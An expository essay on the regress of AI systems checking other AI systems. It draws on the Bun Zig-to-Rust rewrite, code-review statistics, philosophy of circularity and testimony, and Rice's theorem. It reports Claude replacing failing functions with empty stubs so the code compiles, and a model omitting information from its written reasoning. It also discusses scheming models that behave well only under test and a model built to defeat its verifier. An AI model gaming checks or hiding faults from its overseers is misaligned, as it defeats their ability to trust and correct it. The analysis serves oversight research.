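# Using AI systems to verify or explain other AI systems: the regress of checkers and the place of trust

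## What it means for one AI to check another, and how the regress arises

AI developers use AI models to review other models' work, explain how those models reach their answers, and judge whether they are safe to release. Such a check is only as good as the model that performs it, so that model needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it. This sequence, in which every checker needs another checker before anyone may rely on it, is called the *regress of checkers* and is a new form of an old philosophical problem. The open questions are whether the sequence can stop without circular reasoning, how much assurance people can get without fully understanding a model, and what they must still take on trust.

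### A million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated all of it from the programming language Zig into Rust in eleven days in May 2026. About 64 copies worked at once, at a peak rate of some 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need almost twelve days to read them all. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line before it was added. They saw the changed code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong.

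Sumner read a lot of the code himself. For the rest, he checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies between the old code and the new. He also had two checks that did not depend on Claude's opinion. One was the Rust compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, and which at one stage rejected the work with about 16,000 errors. The other was Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million assertions about how Bun should behave. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the new version.

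Neither check was fully reliable. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude at first replaced the failing functions with empty stubs, which compile but do nothing. The rewrite also introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost identical in the two languages, but in Rust it is left out of the version that users receive, so the work it was supposed to do doesn't happen.

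Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, looked inside a released product that contains the new Bun and concluded that it runs on millions of devices. This shows that the program works well enough to ship, but not that the reviewers were reliable.

The *target model* is the AI model somebody wants to check or explain, such as the copies of Claude that wrote the Rust code. A *checker* is any person, program or other model that judges the target model or its output. In the Bun project, both the compiler and the reviewing copies of Claude were checkers.

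### Why anyone uses AI checkers

The plainest reason to have one AI check another is the volume of work to be checked. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many code changes per engineer. The company reached that target in ten months. Its total volume of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they add that this measure misses defects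 and maintenance problems.

Public projects look similar. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 61% got no review at all. Of those that did, AI alone reviewed 59% and humans alone 10%. In projects with both kinds of author, human-written changes went unreviewed slightly more often than AI-written ones (35% against 29%), so AI authorship does not explain the missing reviews. However, among the reviewed changes in those projects, humans alone handled a quarter of the human-written ones and 8% of the AI-written ones.

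This problem gets worse as AI systems work faster. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work.

Some work is also too difficult for its reviewers to judge. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that human experts correctly answer roughly 65% of GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model correctly answers roughly 94%, though it notes that the comparison is not perfectly clean. If the figures are comparable enough, then when only one of the two is right, it is the model at least five times as often as the expert. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would therefore make the answers less accurate overall.

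### What there is to check

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The computation runs through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, that hold the information the model has extracted from the text so far. How the activations change from one layer to the next depends on billions of other numbers, called *parameters*. Engineers don't choose these by hand. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them in small steps, first so that the model predicts existing text better, and later so that its answers get higher marks from a grader, which may be a person, a test program or another model.

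A model contains no specification for a checker to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, who write that a model's behaviour is "neither expressed intentionally by designers in software program code nor legible (yet)" from its parameters. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research points out that training also discourages a model from mentioning faults in its own work, because doing so lowers its marks.

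People ask for at least three different things when they ask for a check on a model.

They may want to check one output, for example to see whether a piece of code is correct or a proof is valid. The Bun reviewers had this job, and they didn't need to know anything about the model that wrote the code.

An *explainer* is a model that produces an account of how a target model works or why it acted in a certain way. For instance, it might receive another model's activations and write a sentence about what they represent. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the behaviour, whether or not it sounds plausible. If a model finds the answer to a sum in a hint and then presents a tidy derivation, the explanation is unfaithful even if the arithmetic is correct. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and Transformer notes that Anthropic caught Claude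 3.7 Sonnet leaving out key information that it had used. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that his company's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", because advanced models can manipulate it and can complete some multi-step tasks without writing any.

The most demanding thing to ask of a checker is to certify that an AI system will behave well in the future. Past behaviour supports that conclusion only to the extent that the future resembles the past. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, told Transformer that good behaviour in chatbots and other limited roles is "very little evidence" about models that are much more capable and work much more independently.

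Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at the others. A correct program can come with a false account of how the model wrote it. A faithful account of how a model reached one answer does not settle what the same model will do later with access to a company's servers. Even if reviewers have passed everything a model wrote, that does not show the model is trustworthy, because trustworthiness also concerns the many outputs it has not yet produced.

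### The argument in steps

The regress arises for all three jobs, and it needs only three premises.

1. Nobody may rely on anything (an output, an explanation, a certificate) that has not passed a check.
2. Every check is the work of some checker.
3. Whoever relies on a check relies on its checker.

Anyone who relies on the approval Bun's AI reviewers gave the code also relies on the reviewers (premise 3). The reviewers must therefore have passed a check (premise 1), and that check had a checker (premise 2), in this case Sumner. The same steps apply to him.

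Ancient sceptics identified three ways such a sequence can go: an infinite regress, a circle, or a belief that nothing supports. *The Regress Problem* traces this analysis to Sextus Empiricus and to the five "modes" that Diogenes Laertius attributed to Agrippa and his school. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the same three outcomes as Agrippa's trilemma.

In an endless chain of checkers, each model is checked by another and none is the last. The usual objection, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Infinite Regress Arguments*, is that finite minds could not justify anything this way. But a finite chain has a problem too. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats evaluators as agents that can tell some situations apart and not others, and ranks them by how finely they discriminate. With finitely many situations, the ranking has a top, and a chain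 of ever sharper evaluators would reach it in finitely many steps. Each step would still rest on an evaluator whose adequacy nobody had certified.

In a circle, the chain comes back to something it was supposed to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* applies the term to arguments that defend a source's reliability with premises from that same source. Similarly, a *circular check* is one whose result counts as evidence only if the thing being checked is already reliable. A crude example is asking a model whether it answers questions honestly. Having two copies of a model vouch for each other is nearly circular, but not entirely, because a copy that looks for errors from a fresh start can find real ones, as happened in the Bun project.

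That leaves a stopping point that the chain does not check. Everything a chain relies on without checking is its *trust base*. For Bun it included the compiler, the old tests, the computers that ran them and Sumner's own judgement. Stopping points differ a good deal in quality. *Grading the Graders* (2026) accepts three sorts: the core of a program that settles a question by a fixed procedure, a definition, and a convention such as the units of measurement at which every chain of calibration ends. Even the best of these relies on more than it seems to. For mathematical proofs verified by the program Lean, *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) lists what a reader must still trust: Lean's central checking routine, the compiler that built it, the operating system under that, and the translation of the original claim into Lean's language. It also lists the reasoning of the AI model that found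 the proof, which goes too far, because the attraction of Lean is that it checks a proof in the same way whoever or whatever wrote it.

A chain of checkers ideally ends in *ground truth*, an answer known independently of the models under test. If a programmer hides a bug in a file and asks an AI reviewer to look for it, she can tell without consulting any model whether the reviewer found it.

### A person at the end of the chain

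The common remedy is to put a human at the end of the chain of checkers. In *AI auditing AI*, Shark asks who audits the auditor and concludes that human judgement "must remain the final arbiter". This may well be the right way to allocate responsibility, but it does not fully answer the regress, because a person is also a checker and premise 3 makes no exception for people.

The value of a human check depends largely on what the reviewer looks at. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered a question about how they use AI in reviewing, 79% said they use it to understand the change under review. If a reviewer knows the code mainly through a model's summary, that model is in the trust base, and human approval adds less assurance than it appears to.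 Most of the surveyed developers thought AI had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, probably because overload drives people to the tools. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" changes.

Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors examine the responsible staff orally, without AI assistance, and halt work that nobody can explain. This would restore some meaning to the approval, but it would not help where the work exceeds what any examiner can judge. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a person who tests a checker more discerning than she is may find that it distinguishes two cases that look identical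 to her, but she cannot tell whether its answers about them are right.

People checking an automated system can miss its mistakes through inattention as well as lack of competence. The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, even though information that would have exposed the mistake was available to them.

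The person is still useful despite all this. Before Sumner merged the rewrite, he verified by hand that the tests were running and that nothing had skipped them. This check was small enough for one person to do competently, and it concerned something other than a model's opinion of its own work.

### Where the argument can give way

Proof methods from computer science cast doubt on premise 3. They let a simple procedure confirm an answer from a model that nobody trusts. The user still relies on the procedure, but it can be short enough for a person to read. Experiments with hidden bugs or deliberately trained-in motives bear on premise 2, because researchers can score the checker against a known answer without consulting another checker. The scores are informative only as long as the test cases resemble the real ones.

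Other evidence makes the regress harder to escape. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, a second check adds less than the effort it takes would suggest, and lengthening the chain helps little. There are also theorems about what no checker can certify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), for example, contends that appointing advanced AI systems to supervise others moves the gap in certification elsewhere without ever closing it.

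Premise 1 is the one people abandon in practice. Developers release models after only partial checks, and proposals for handing work over to AI systems are mostly about how much checking is enough for the stakes. Whether this is a lapse or a normal part of relying on anything depends on whether premise 1 is a reasonable demand. People rely on their eyesight without first checking that it is reliable, and it is unclear how they could check it without using it.

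## Philosophical arguments about circular support and justified trust

The problem about eyesight is old in philosophy, and much of the recent discussion starts from William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), which asks whether people can have good reasons to believe that perception, memory or reasoning is reliable. Alston calls a source reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it, even if it would fail in some imagined ones.

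### Checking eyesight by looking

The simplest argument for the reliability of perception appeals to its track record. Suppose somebody believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and Alston looks and sees it. If he checked many such beliefs and found that 97% were true, he could infer that perception is reliable. But he used his own eyes to check every belief, so the argument already relies on perception. Sending another person to look doesn't change this, and neither does using a camera, because somebody must look at the photograph. A second instrument could read the photograph and a third could record the second's output, but somebody would still have to use their senses to learn the result.

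Less direct arguments have the same problem. Perception lets people predict events, and different observers usually agree about what is in front of them. But people have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to find out what other observers think.

Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. He calls the track-record argument epistemically circular because anyone who uses it must already treat perception as reliable in practice in order to accept the premises. The argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, since its premises are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of perception.

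Alston claims that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person who forms a belief by looking is justified in holding it as long as she has no strong reason to distrust it. Then she doesn't need to establish first that perception in general is reliable. Her premises are justified, and the argument can pass that justification on to the conclusion. But it can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because that person will reject the premises.

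This is little help to someone choosing between sources. In a later passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston concedes that the same could be said of crystal-ball gazing, since if it is reliable, checking its record by more gazing will show that it is. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, a 2016 reply to Alston, argues that accepting such arguments has worse consequences than even he thought.

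An AI model is not a basic source in Alston's sense, because people can compare its answers with known ones or run its code against tests that somebody else wrote, as Sumner did with Bun. A developer who relies on a model's assessment of itself therefore can't claim that there was no alternative, as everyone can about eyesight. But a developer could remove the alternatives by having one family of models write the code, the tests and the reviews, and also grade the reviewers. Every argument for the family's reliability would then rely on the family's own output.

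### A gauge that cannot fail

Jonathan Vogel (2000) used this kind of circularity to object to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In his example, a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads, although she has no evidence that it works. Each day she notes the reading, forms a belief about the tank from it, and observes that the two match. After enough days she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*.

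In Vogel's story the gauge works, so a reliabilist has to approve each step and then the conclusion. The fault is easier to see with a stuck gauge. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum has Roxanne's brother drive or partly refill the car every day, so that she never knows what level to expect and doesn't notice that the gauge isn't moving.

| Day | Fuel in the tank | Gauge reading | Roxanne's belief about the tank | Her score for the gauge | Score using a dipstick |
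|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Full | Full | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Three-quarters | Full | Full | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | Half | Full | Full | Correct | Wrong |
| 4 | A quarter | Full | Full | Correct | Wrong |

Roxanne's scores would be the same for any gauge whatever, because she copies the fourth column from the third.

The objection also applies to theories other than reliabilism. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes a man who tests his colour vision by judging the colour of cards from how they look, then noting that his judgements match how they look. This test seems legitimate under any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before there is reason to think it reliable. Many philosophers hold such a theory, and *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alston, Alvin Goldman and Ernest Sosa among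 them.

Vogel and Cohen disagree about which step to reject. Vogel rejects the last one, because he holds that nobody may use a rule to establish its own reliability. Cohen replies that an earlier step already fails. Without an independent check, he argues, the man with the cards isn't entitled to conclude that his vision worked even once, so it makes little sense to grant him a perfect record and then forbid him to conclude from it that his vision is reliable.

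Titelbaum argues that an investigation that could not have counted against a claim cannot support it either, a point that applies easily to checks on AI. He calls an investigation "no-lose" when three conditions hold. The investigator starts with no justification for the claim, she knows in advance that the investigation will not justify believing the claim is false, and she knows that if the claim is true she will end up justified in believing it. Leaving aside some exceptions, such as cases of memory loss, he argues that no correct theory of justification allows all three to hold at once. In one of his examples, a king has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. He orders the jester to recount his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear convincing stories either way, so he learns nothing about the jester, even if every story is true.

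Probability theory gives the same verdict. A result changes the odds that a source is reliable according to this rule:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the result if the source is reliable ÷ probability of the result if it is not)

Roxanne is certain to record a match whether or not the gauge works, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the gauge works stay the same. If she checked it against a dipstick, a working gauge would match nearly every time and a stuck one only occasionally, so a run of matches would raise the odds a great deal.

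Bootstrapping also fails to justify more trust in a source that already deserves some. Cohen considers a reader who knows that a newspaper is reliable, reads its first sentence, believes it, and counts this as a success for the paper. She already expected the sentence to be true, so she has learned only its content. Similarly, suppose a checker known to be right nine times in ten gives ten verdicts that nobody checks. Someone who records ten successes ignores the probability that all ten verdicts are right, which is about 35% if the checker's errors are independent.

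### Models that vouch for themselves or for their copies

Asking a source whether it is reliable is a slightly different mistake from Roxanne's. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, calls it self-verification and illustrates it with an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond, a visitor, asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes, although a knave would have given the same answer.

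The answer is slightly informative. If Raymond thought the three types equally likely, "yes" raises the probability of a knight from 33% to 40%, because half of the fools would have said no. But it raises the probability of a knave by the same amount. Asking a language model whether it reports its reasoning honestly is informative in the same limited way. A badly confused model might reveal its confusion, but we would expect a competent deceiver, which is what people worry about, to say yes just as an honest model would.

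AI models can bootstrap too. Suppose a model answers a thousand questions and then marks its answers without a key. If it marks by the same process that produced the answers, it will give itself a high score that measures its consistency. It may still notice some slips on a second reading, so the procedure is less empty than Roxanne's, but it will never mark down an error that it makes every time.

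Barnett defends a qualified version of the view that appealing to a doubtful source about its own reliability is wrong simply because it is wrong to rely on a doubtful source about anything. If he is right, self-reference is not the problem, and having two unverified models judge each other is hardly better than having one judge itself.

Agreement from a near copy of a model, such as a second instance or a version with slightly different training, may add little evidence that an answer is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, so the odds that a given answer is right are 9 to 1. A second model, also right 90% of the time but with independent errors, agrees with the first in 90% of the cases where the first is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. Its agreement raises the odds to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. A near copy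 might agree in 98% of the cases where the first model is right and 90% of those where it is wrong. Its agreement raises the odds only to 9.8 to 1, or just under 91%. Experiments are needed to measure how closely the errors of real models overlap.

A copy's objections can be much more useful than its approval. If it reports that a function crashes on an empty file, a programmer can check by running the function on one, without having to trust the copy. If it reports that it found nothing wrong, the programmer often has no comparable test to run and has to rely on how thoroughly the copy looked.

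### Whether a speaker deserves belief by default

People learn most of what they know, including their own date of birth, from other people. If relying on an unverified source is always wrong, it is hard to see how they could be entitled to believe any of it.

David Hume accepted the demand for verification and thought people could meet it. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he held that testimony deserves belief only because experience has shown that witnesses' reports usually fit the facts. He considered testimony suspect when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently.

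Thomas Reid disagreed. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he described two natural tendencies made for each other, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. He pointed out that if belief in testimony came from experience, it would be weakest in children, who believe nearly everything they are told. But he saw limits to this trust and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him.

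C. A. J. Coady strengthened Reid's side in *Testimony* (1992), arguing that Hume's demand depends on an ambiguity in "experience". If the word means what humanity has observed, each person knows nearly all of that through testimony, and the argument is circular. If it means what one individual has observed, it covers far too few reports to support a general conclusion. Coady also argued that testimony couldn't be wholly unreliable. An outsider who found a community whose utterances never matched the facts would have no way to work out what the words meant, and so no reason to regard them as reports.

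In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge defended his Acceptance Principle, under which a person is entitled to accept something that is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He argued that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources, other things being equal, aim at truth.

These arguments give much less support for trusting a trained model than for trusting a human speaker. Reid paired a tendency to believe others with a tendency to tell the truth. People still tend to believe fluent statements, but a model may not tend to tell the truth, because training rewards it for predicting text and pleasing a grader, and either can reward falsehood. Coady's argument concerns a whole community's use of language. A model's words get their meaning from human use, so they would keep that meaning even if nearly everything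 the model said about its own activations were false. Burge's inference from intelligibility to rationality is weaker when engineers have trained a system on intelligible text until it produces more of it. His principle also gives way when there are reasons for doubt. Greenblatt gives one such reason, which is that training discourages models from mentioning faults in their own work. It applies at least when a model is describing that work.

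Hume's demand, on the other hand, is easier to meet for models than for people. Developers can ask a model the same question ten thousand times with small variations, or restart it without any memory of the last attempt, which nobody can do with a human witness. They can therefore build up a record for that model on that kind of question. Coady's objection still applies, because whoever compiles the questions relies on other people for many of the answers, but those people's answers do not depend on the model.

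### Relying on experts

John Hardwig argued that even scientists must rely on work they cannot check. The central example in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a physics experiment to measure the lifetime of charmed particles, reported in a paper with 99 authors. No single physicist could have done all of the work, because it would have taken too long and required several kinds of expertise that no one person had. Each author therefore believed the result partly because of evidence that only colleagues had. On Hardwig's view, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knower is the group. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that this reliance depends on colleagues' honesty as well as their competence, and that peer review and replication do not make it unnecessary.

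So users' inability to redo an AI checker's work is not in itself an objection to using one. But for every part of the physics paper, some person understood the evidence and would have been answerable for faking it. If a model produces an analysis and other models review it, there may be no such person for some of the parts. Hardwig's argument supports depending on others who have good reasons, but it doesn't cover cases where nobody can tell whether anyone has them.

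Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) describes five kinds of evidence the novice can use, and some are much more useful than others when the experts are AI models.

A novice listening to two experts argue may not be able to assess their technical premises, but Goldman thinks she can sometimes tell who answers the other's objections and who dodges them, and take that as an indirect sign of expertise. This sign is much less useful with language models. Developers train them to produce responses that people rate highly, so a model can easily produce a smooth rebuttal even when it is wrong. The novice can still rely on the parts of an argument that she can verify herself, such as a calculation simple enough to repeat.

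A novice can also count how many other experts agree. But Goldman warns that if a guru's followers would repeat whatever he said, true or false, their agreement adds no support to his view. A second expert's agreement adds support only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong, though she doesn't need to have reached her view in complete isolation. Ten copies of one model are much like the guru and his followers, so their agreement adds little. Agreement among models from different developers counts for more, though less than it appears to if they were trained on much the same text.

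The third kind is appraisal by people who are experts on the experts, which includes degrees, professional licences and prizes. The equivalents for AI are published test results and outside audits, which are useful to the extent that the appraiser has an independent way to check the system. If an audit consists of another model's opinion, the reader still needs a reason to trust that second model. People who rely on human credentials also assume, though they rarely say so, that someone who has passed medical exams will be competent at related tasks the exams left out. Experience with human doctors supports that assumption, but there is far less experience to support it for a new model.

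Goldman next considers interests and biases. Other things being equal, an expert paid by one side deserves less weight. The company that sells a model has an interest in the model's reputation, and training may have given the model a tendency to flatter or to hide failures. A user can learn about the company's interest from ordinary sources. Tendencies acquired in training are harder to discover, and comparing the available models will not reveal any that they all share. Goldman saw the same danger in human disciplines whose members share a bias.

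The last is the expert's track record. Goldman points out that a novice can check this record even in a field she doesn't understand, because a claim can be beyond her at one time and easy to check at another. She can't calculate when an eclipse will occur, but she can go outside and look on the predicted day. Of the five kinds of evidence, this one holds up best for AI models. Before anyone relies on a model, developers can ask it thousands of questions whose answers will become available. But the record remains thin on questions that people cannot settle even afterwards, which is where checkers are most needed. It also doesn't automatically apply to the model's next version. And for a claim such as "this system will not misuse control of the company's servers", the outcome may become known too late to be of use.

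### Trust and mere reliance

Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting a colleague is a different attitude from trusting a ladder. She held that to trust someone is to depend on their good will, whereas one can rely on a person's habits, fears or vanity without trusting them. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that his neighbours used it as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

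On this account, people mostly need to rely on an AI checker rather than trust it. It is uncertain whether a model has anything that could be called good will, but people can use a reviewer that finds bugs without settling that question. The term "trust base" likewise implies nothing about good will. Trust in Baier's fuller sense applies more naturally to the people involved, such as the staff who say they ran the tests and reported all the results, because they can let the public down in a way that a compiler can't.

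Relying on a regularity assumes that it doesn't depend on who is watching. Kant's neighbours could not have relied on his daily walk to tell the time if he had been punctual only when they were checking. An AI model that is *scheming*, that is, pursuing an aim it hides from its developers, might behave well only during tests. Its good record on those tests would then be poor evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

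The other feature is discretion. Baier noted that a person who entrusts something to another usually leaves the other some freedom in how to look after it. A compiler has no such freedom, because a fixed procedure determines what it accepts, but an AI reviewer told to look for anything suspicious has a lot. The more a task leaves to the checker's judgement, the less well its performance can be predicted from its record on narrower tasks, and the closer its users come to needing the good will Baier described, or some substitute for it.

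### A track record in place of understanding

Philosophers of science faced a similar problem with computer simulations, which may take too many steps for any human to follow. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek responded with *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it produces accurate results most of the time, even though nobody can follow every step.

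They name four grounds for judging that a simulation is reliable. Verification and validation test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. Robustness analysis checks whether a result persists when models with different assumptions address the same question. The other two grounds are the history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods and the knowledge of the experts who build and assess the simulation. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They added that reliability can justify believing an algorithm's output but is not enough to justify a doctor's acting on it, because acting also raises ethical questions.

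This answer to the regress is attractive because it requires something people can often obtain. It also escapes the gauge problem so long as the record comes from measurements or known answers. But the four grounds don't all apply equally well to language models. Verification compares a program with its specification, and a trained model has none. Robustness means little if the supposedly different models make the same mistakes. If the experts form their opinions by asking AI systems, their endorsement will depend on the target model itself, or on one much like it.

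In *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019), John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue against giving simulations the default acceptance that Burge gives to speakers. They argue that science has stricter norms than everyday conversation, and that confidence in a simulation should come from empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. Durán and Formanek also ask for evidence, so the two positions are closer than they may look, and both rule out believing a computation just because its output reads well.

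A more basic difficulty is deciding which process "accurate most of the time" describes. Alston noticed this problem with a man who sees a tree. The man is using a process for recognising trees, one for recognising nearby trees and one for judging his surroundings by sight, and the three may differ in reliability. Similarly, a model that reviews a change to Bun is reviewing code, reviewing Rust and reviewing code written by another copy of itself, and its accuracy may differ across the three. A developer who reports only the most flattering figure could mislead readers without saying anything false.

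A checker can also be right almost every time and still fail completely at its task. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, uses a variant of a lottery case to argue against equating justification or knowledge with a high proportion of true beliefs. In the familiar version, the holder of one ticket in a million believes that it will lose. Her way of forming that belief is right 999,999 times in a million, yet many philosophers deny that she knows it. Similarly, if one code change in ten thousand contains sabotage, a program that approves everything is right 99.99% of the time and never catches a saboteur. To detect this failure, testers must score the checker separately on changes known to contain sabotage, and since real cases are rare, they usually have to plant some.

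### Why stopping points differ

Alston argues that no one, however careful, can avoid unchecked reliance altogether. Someone who tries to show that a belief is justified, then that every premise she used is justified, and so on until no question remains, will soon need a source whose reliability is still in question, because there are only a few kinds of source. He writes that she can tie down any single belief as securely as she likes, but she can't also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope. Alston doesn't think this supports scepticism, because a belief can be justified without anyone having completed the demonstration. He also tries to assess basic sources from a practical standpoint that does not presuppose them, but Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that this attempt fails as well.

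Nobody can therefore meet the demand that everything pass a check before anyone relies on it, for AI or for anything else. But it doesn't follow that a developer may stop checking wherever it is convenient. Roxanne relies on her eyes to read the gauge and would rely on them again to read a dipstick, so neither method checks her eyesight. The dipstick is still a much better test, because its reading could have differed from the gauge's.

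Every check on an AI system depends on human senses, memory and reasoning, so this dependence gives no reason to prefer one check to another. A chain of checks that ends in a known answer also depends on the answer being right and the test resembling the real task. A chain that ends in approval from a near copy of the system being checked depends instead on the copy not sharing that system's faults, which is close to what the check was meant to test.

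It is less clear how independent a check has to be. Titelbaum complains that philosophers who ask for an independent check say very little about what independence requires. Complete independence is too much to ask, since Roxanne reads both the dipstick and the gauge with the same eyes. A workable standard is that the check should be likely to give a different result if the target has the particular fault. A test suite meets this standard when the fault is a crash on an empty file, but it is much harder to say what check would meet it when the fault is a motive that a model has reason to hide.

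## Theorems about what no checker can certify

Results about computation and observation bear on whether a perfect check for hidden motives could exist. Those about computation show that no procedure can settle certain questions for every program, and those about observation show that a checker can't certify anything that depends on differences it can't detect.

### Rice's theorem

Suppose a company wants a checker that reads the code of any program and answers whether that program will ever output the company's master password. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no such checker can be right about every program.

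Every possible program can be assigned a number. Program *x* computes a function φₓ, which gives an output for every input on which the program finishes and is undefined for inputs on which it runs forever. A property of behaviour is a set *P* of such functions, and it is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem is that for every non-trivial *P*, no algorithm can take any number *x* and always answer correctly, in finitely many steps, whether φₓ belongs to *P*. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as how many lines it has, which a program can count.

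The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Suppose the password checker existed. For any program A and input *i*, we could write a new program that runs A on *i*, discards A's output, and then outputs the password. The new program outputs the password if and only if A finishes on *i*. Running the checker on the new program's code would therefore show whether A finishes, for any A and *i*, which contradicts Turing's result. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property, with a suitable program in place of the step that outputs the password.

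*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI version of the contradiction. A model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model then misbehaves if judged aligned and behaves well if judged misaligned, so the verifier is wrong either way.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular one. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never output the password. "Undecidable" describes a question about an infinite collection of programs. A yes-or-no question about a single program is always decidable, because either the procedure that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct, although people may not know which.

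A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting the cases it can't settle. The Rust compiler that Sumner relied on rejects code that might misuse memory in certain ways, unless the programmer marks the code as unsafe, so it also rejects some programs that would have run without trouble. Programmers accept this and write code that the compiler can check.

Melo and colleagues conclude from the theorem that developers should change how they build AI systems rather than give up on verification. They stress that the theorem is about arbitrary systems. If developers start from components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, they can build infinitely many different systems, all of them safe.

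Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that judges each output before releasing it and substitutes a harmless reply if the output fails. The filter works for any model that always finishes running, provided somebody can write the judging program. Writing that program is easy in their example of an image classifier, where the filter only has to keep a probability between 0 and 1. Nobody knows how to write an equally exact rule for harmful advice, and Melo and colleagues name this as the main practical difficulty.

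### A tower of supervisors

José Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that using one AI to supervise another can't get around Rice's theorem. He first considers systems that rewrite themselves, and models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status.

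He then turns to the supervisor, which can miss a violation if it examines only part of the system's behaviour. He argues that to audit all of it, the supervisor must be able to represent anything the system might do, so it must be *Turing-complete*, meaning that it could run any program if it had enough memory. He concludes that an adequate supervisor of a general AI is itself a general AI. If it also modifies itself, nobody can decide in general whether it will remain a correct supervisor, and the same is true of whatever supervises it. A finite tower of supervisors therefore has an uncertified one at the top, and making the tower infinite would leave every level uncertified.

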